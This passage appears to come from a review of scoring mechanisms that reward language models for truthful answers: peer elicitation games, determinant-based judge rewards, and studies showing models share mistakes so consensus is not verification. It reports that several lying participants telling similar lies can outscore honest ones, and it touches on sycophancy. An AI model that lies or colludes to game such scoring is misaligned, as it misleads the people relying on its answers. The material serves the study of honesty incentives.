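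A high score is also only weak evidence that an answer is correct. The correlation between score and correctness was 0.19 with a half-billion-parameter forecaster and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. Direct grading by a 7-billion-parameter model gave a correlation of 0.24, so a centre with a strong judge it trusts does better to have that judge grade the answers directly. The score was more useful for comparing performance across whole subjects, although the correlation between its average and accuracy ranged from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

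Liars who work together are harder to penalise. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter forecaster, a single liar scored below the honest participants, but two or three liars scored above them. When several participants tell similar lies, reading one lie makes the others easier for the forecaster to predict. With a 360-million-parameter forecaster, honest participants still scored higher when two of the four lied, but the results were mixed when three did.

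Private knowledge is also a problem, because a participant gains nothing by revealing a fact that has no bearing on what anyone else writes. For example, a cardiologist whose colleagues all studied the liver has no incentive to share what only a cardiologist would know. Qiu and colleagues recommend a large and varied group to reduce both problems, but call this a heuristic, not a robust solution.

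### Models that judge one another

In a *peer elicitation game*, one model writes answers and several others judge whether each answer is correct. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, reward the judges using Kong's determinant rule. For each pair of judges, the centre splits the questions into two batches, counts each combination of verdicts in a two-by-two table for each batch, and multiplies the determinants of the two tables.

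Suppose each batch has four questions, and in both batches two judges agree that two answers are correct and two are incorrect. The determinant of each batch's table is 2 × 2 − 0 × 0 = 4, and the judges' score is the product of the two determinants, 16. If one judge calls every answer correct, one row of each table is empty and both judges score zero. If one judge reverses every verdict, both determinants become −4 and the score is still 16.

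Chen and colleagues show that honest verdicts maximise a judge's expected reward whatever the other judges do. They assume the questions are similar, each judge treats all of them alike, and the judges' opinions are independent given the correct verdict. After each round, the software adjusts the probabilities the judges give to their verdicts, without retraining the models. The proof that this process converges to honest verdicts assumes that the judges start close to honesty and stay there.

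With three judges of about 7 billion parameters each, the majority verdict picked the right answer more often than four existing methods did. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, it was right 87.0 per cent of the time, compared with 78.0 per cent for the best of the other methods. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the figures were 70.7 and 60.0 per cent. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, they were 22.5 and 18.1 per cent, both below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options.

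Most of the improvement came from the weaker judges. On ARC-Challenge, the two weaker judges rose from 57 and 60 per cent to 86, while the strongest rose from 83 to 85. The game helped the judges settle on better answers, but a reward for agreement might have had a similar effect if the strongest judge was also the most confident. Chen and colleagues compared their game with one that rewards agreement between the writer and a single judge, but not with one that rewards simple agreement among the judges.

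### When models share mistakes

Chen and colleagues justify the independence assumption by pointing out that the judges run separately. This prevents judges from copying each other's verdicts, but they could still have learned the same mistake. Two judges who are wrong about exactly the same questions still earn 16 in the example above.

In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) asked five open models, with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters, yes-or-no questions about facts, common sense, expert knowledge and future events. They sampled each model 25 times per question and combined the answers using five methods, including majority voting and weighting by stated confidence. None of the methods was consistently more accurate than a single sample. On the forecasting questions, all five methods did about as well as guessing.

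One of the five methods picks the answer that is more common than the models predicted, which is the answer with the highest information score under Prelec's rule. On 35 expert questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, the opposite of its answer was right 80 per cent of the time. The method works when a minority of respondents know the truth and also know that most others don't. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that the models rarely form such a minority. The models were much better at predicting one another's answers than at judging which answers were true.

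Adding more models or more randomness didn't make the errors independent. In a set of mathematics questions, when several models got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53 per cent of the time. Making the sampling more random changed a model's most common answer for only 2.9 per cent of the questions.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also showed the models strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. The strings had no correct answer, but some pairs of models still agreed more often than chance, with a correlation of up to 0.35. If all four letters are equally common, two models with a correlation of 0.35 agree on 51 per cent of the strings, compared with 25 per cent by chance. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, which rewards agreement on the same question and subtracts agreement across different ones, would give them an average of 0.26 points per string. Like the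 students who graded essays by length, the models share a signal unrelated to the question.

These experiments test ways of choosing an answer, not ways of training a model, so they don't contradict the finding that Prelec's score reduces sycophancy. That score rewards a model for reporting what it believes, and Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that it would preserve a false belief. Shared mistakes matter more when the scores are used to find out what is true. Letting models exchange beliefs doesn't remove the problem. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) studied such exchanges among models with up to 9 billion parameters and found that some groups confidently agreed on false claims.

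Agreement is more informative when different models make different mistakes. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), other models helped to choose among 12 answers written by one strong model. On all seven benchmarks, the answer with the most support across models was correct more often than the strong model's own most frequent answer, by 0.5 to 20 percentage points. The paper's explanation is that the models' errors were less alike than those of repeated samples from one model.

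Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that how often a model repeats the same wrong answer varies widely between sets of mathematics problems. They looked at problems where a model's most common answer was wrong. On one set of competition problems, that answer made up 65 to 87 per cent of all the wrong answers, depending on the model. On problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, it made up only 20 to 63 per cent. A centre that cannot check any answers has no direct way to find out which kind of question it is asking.
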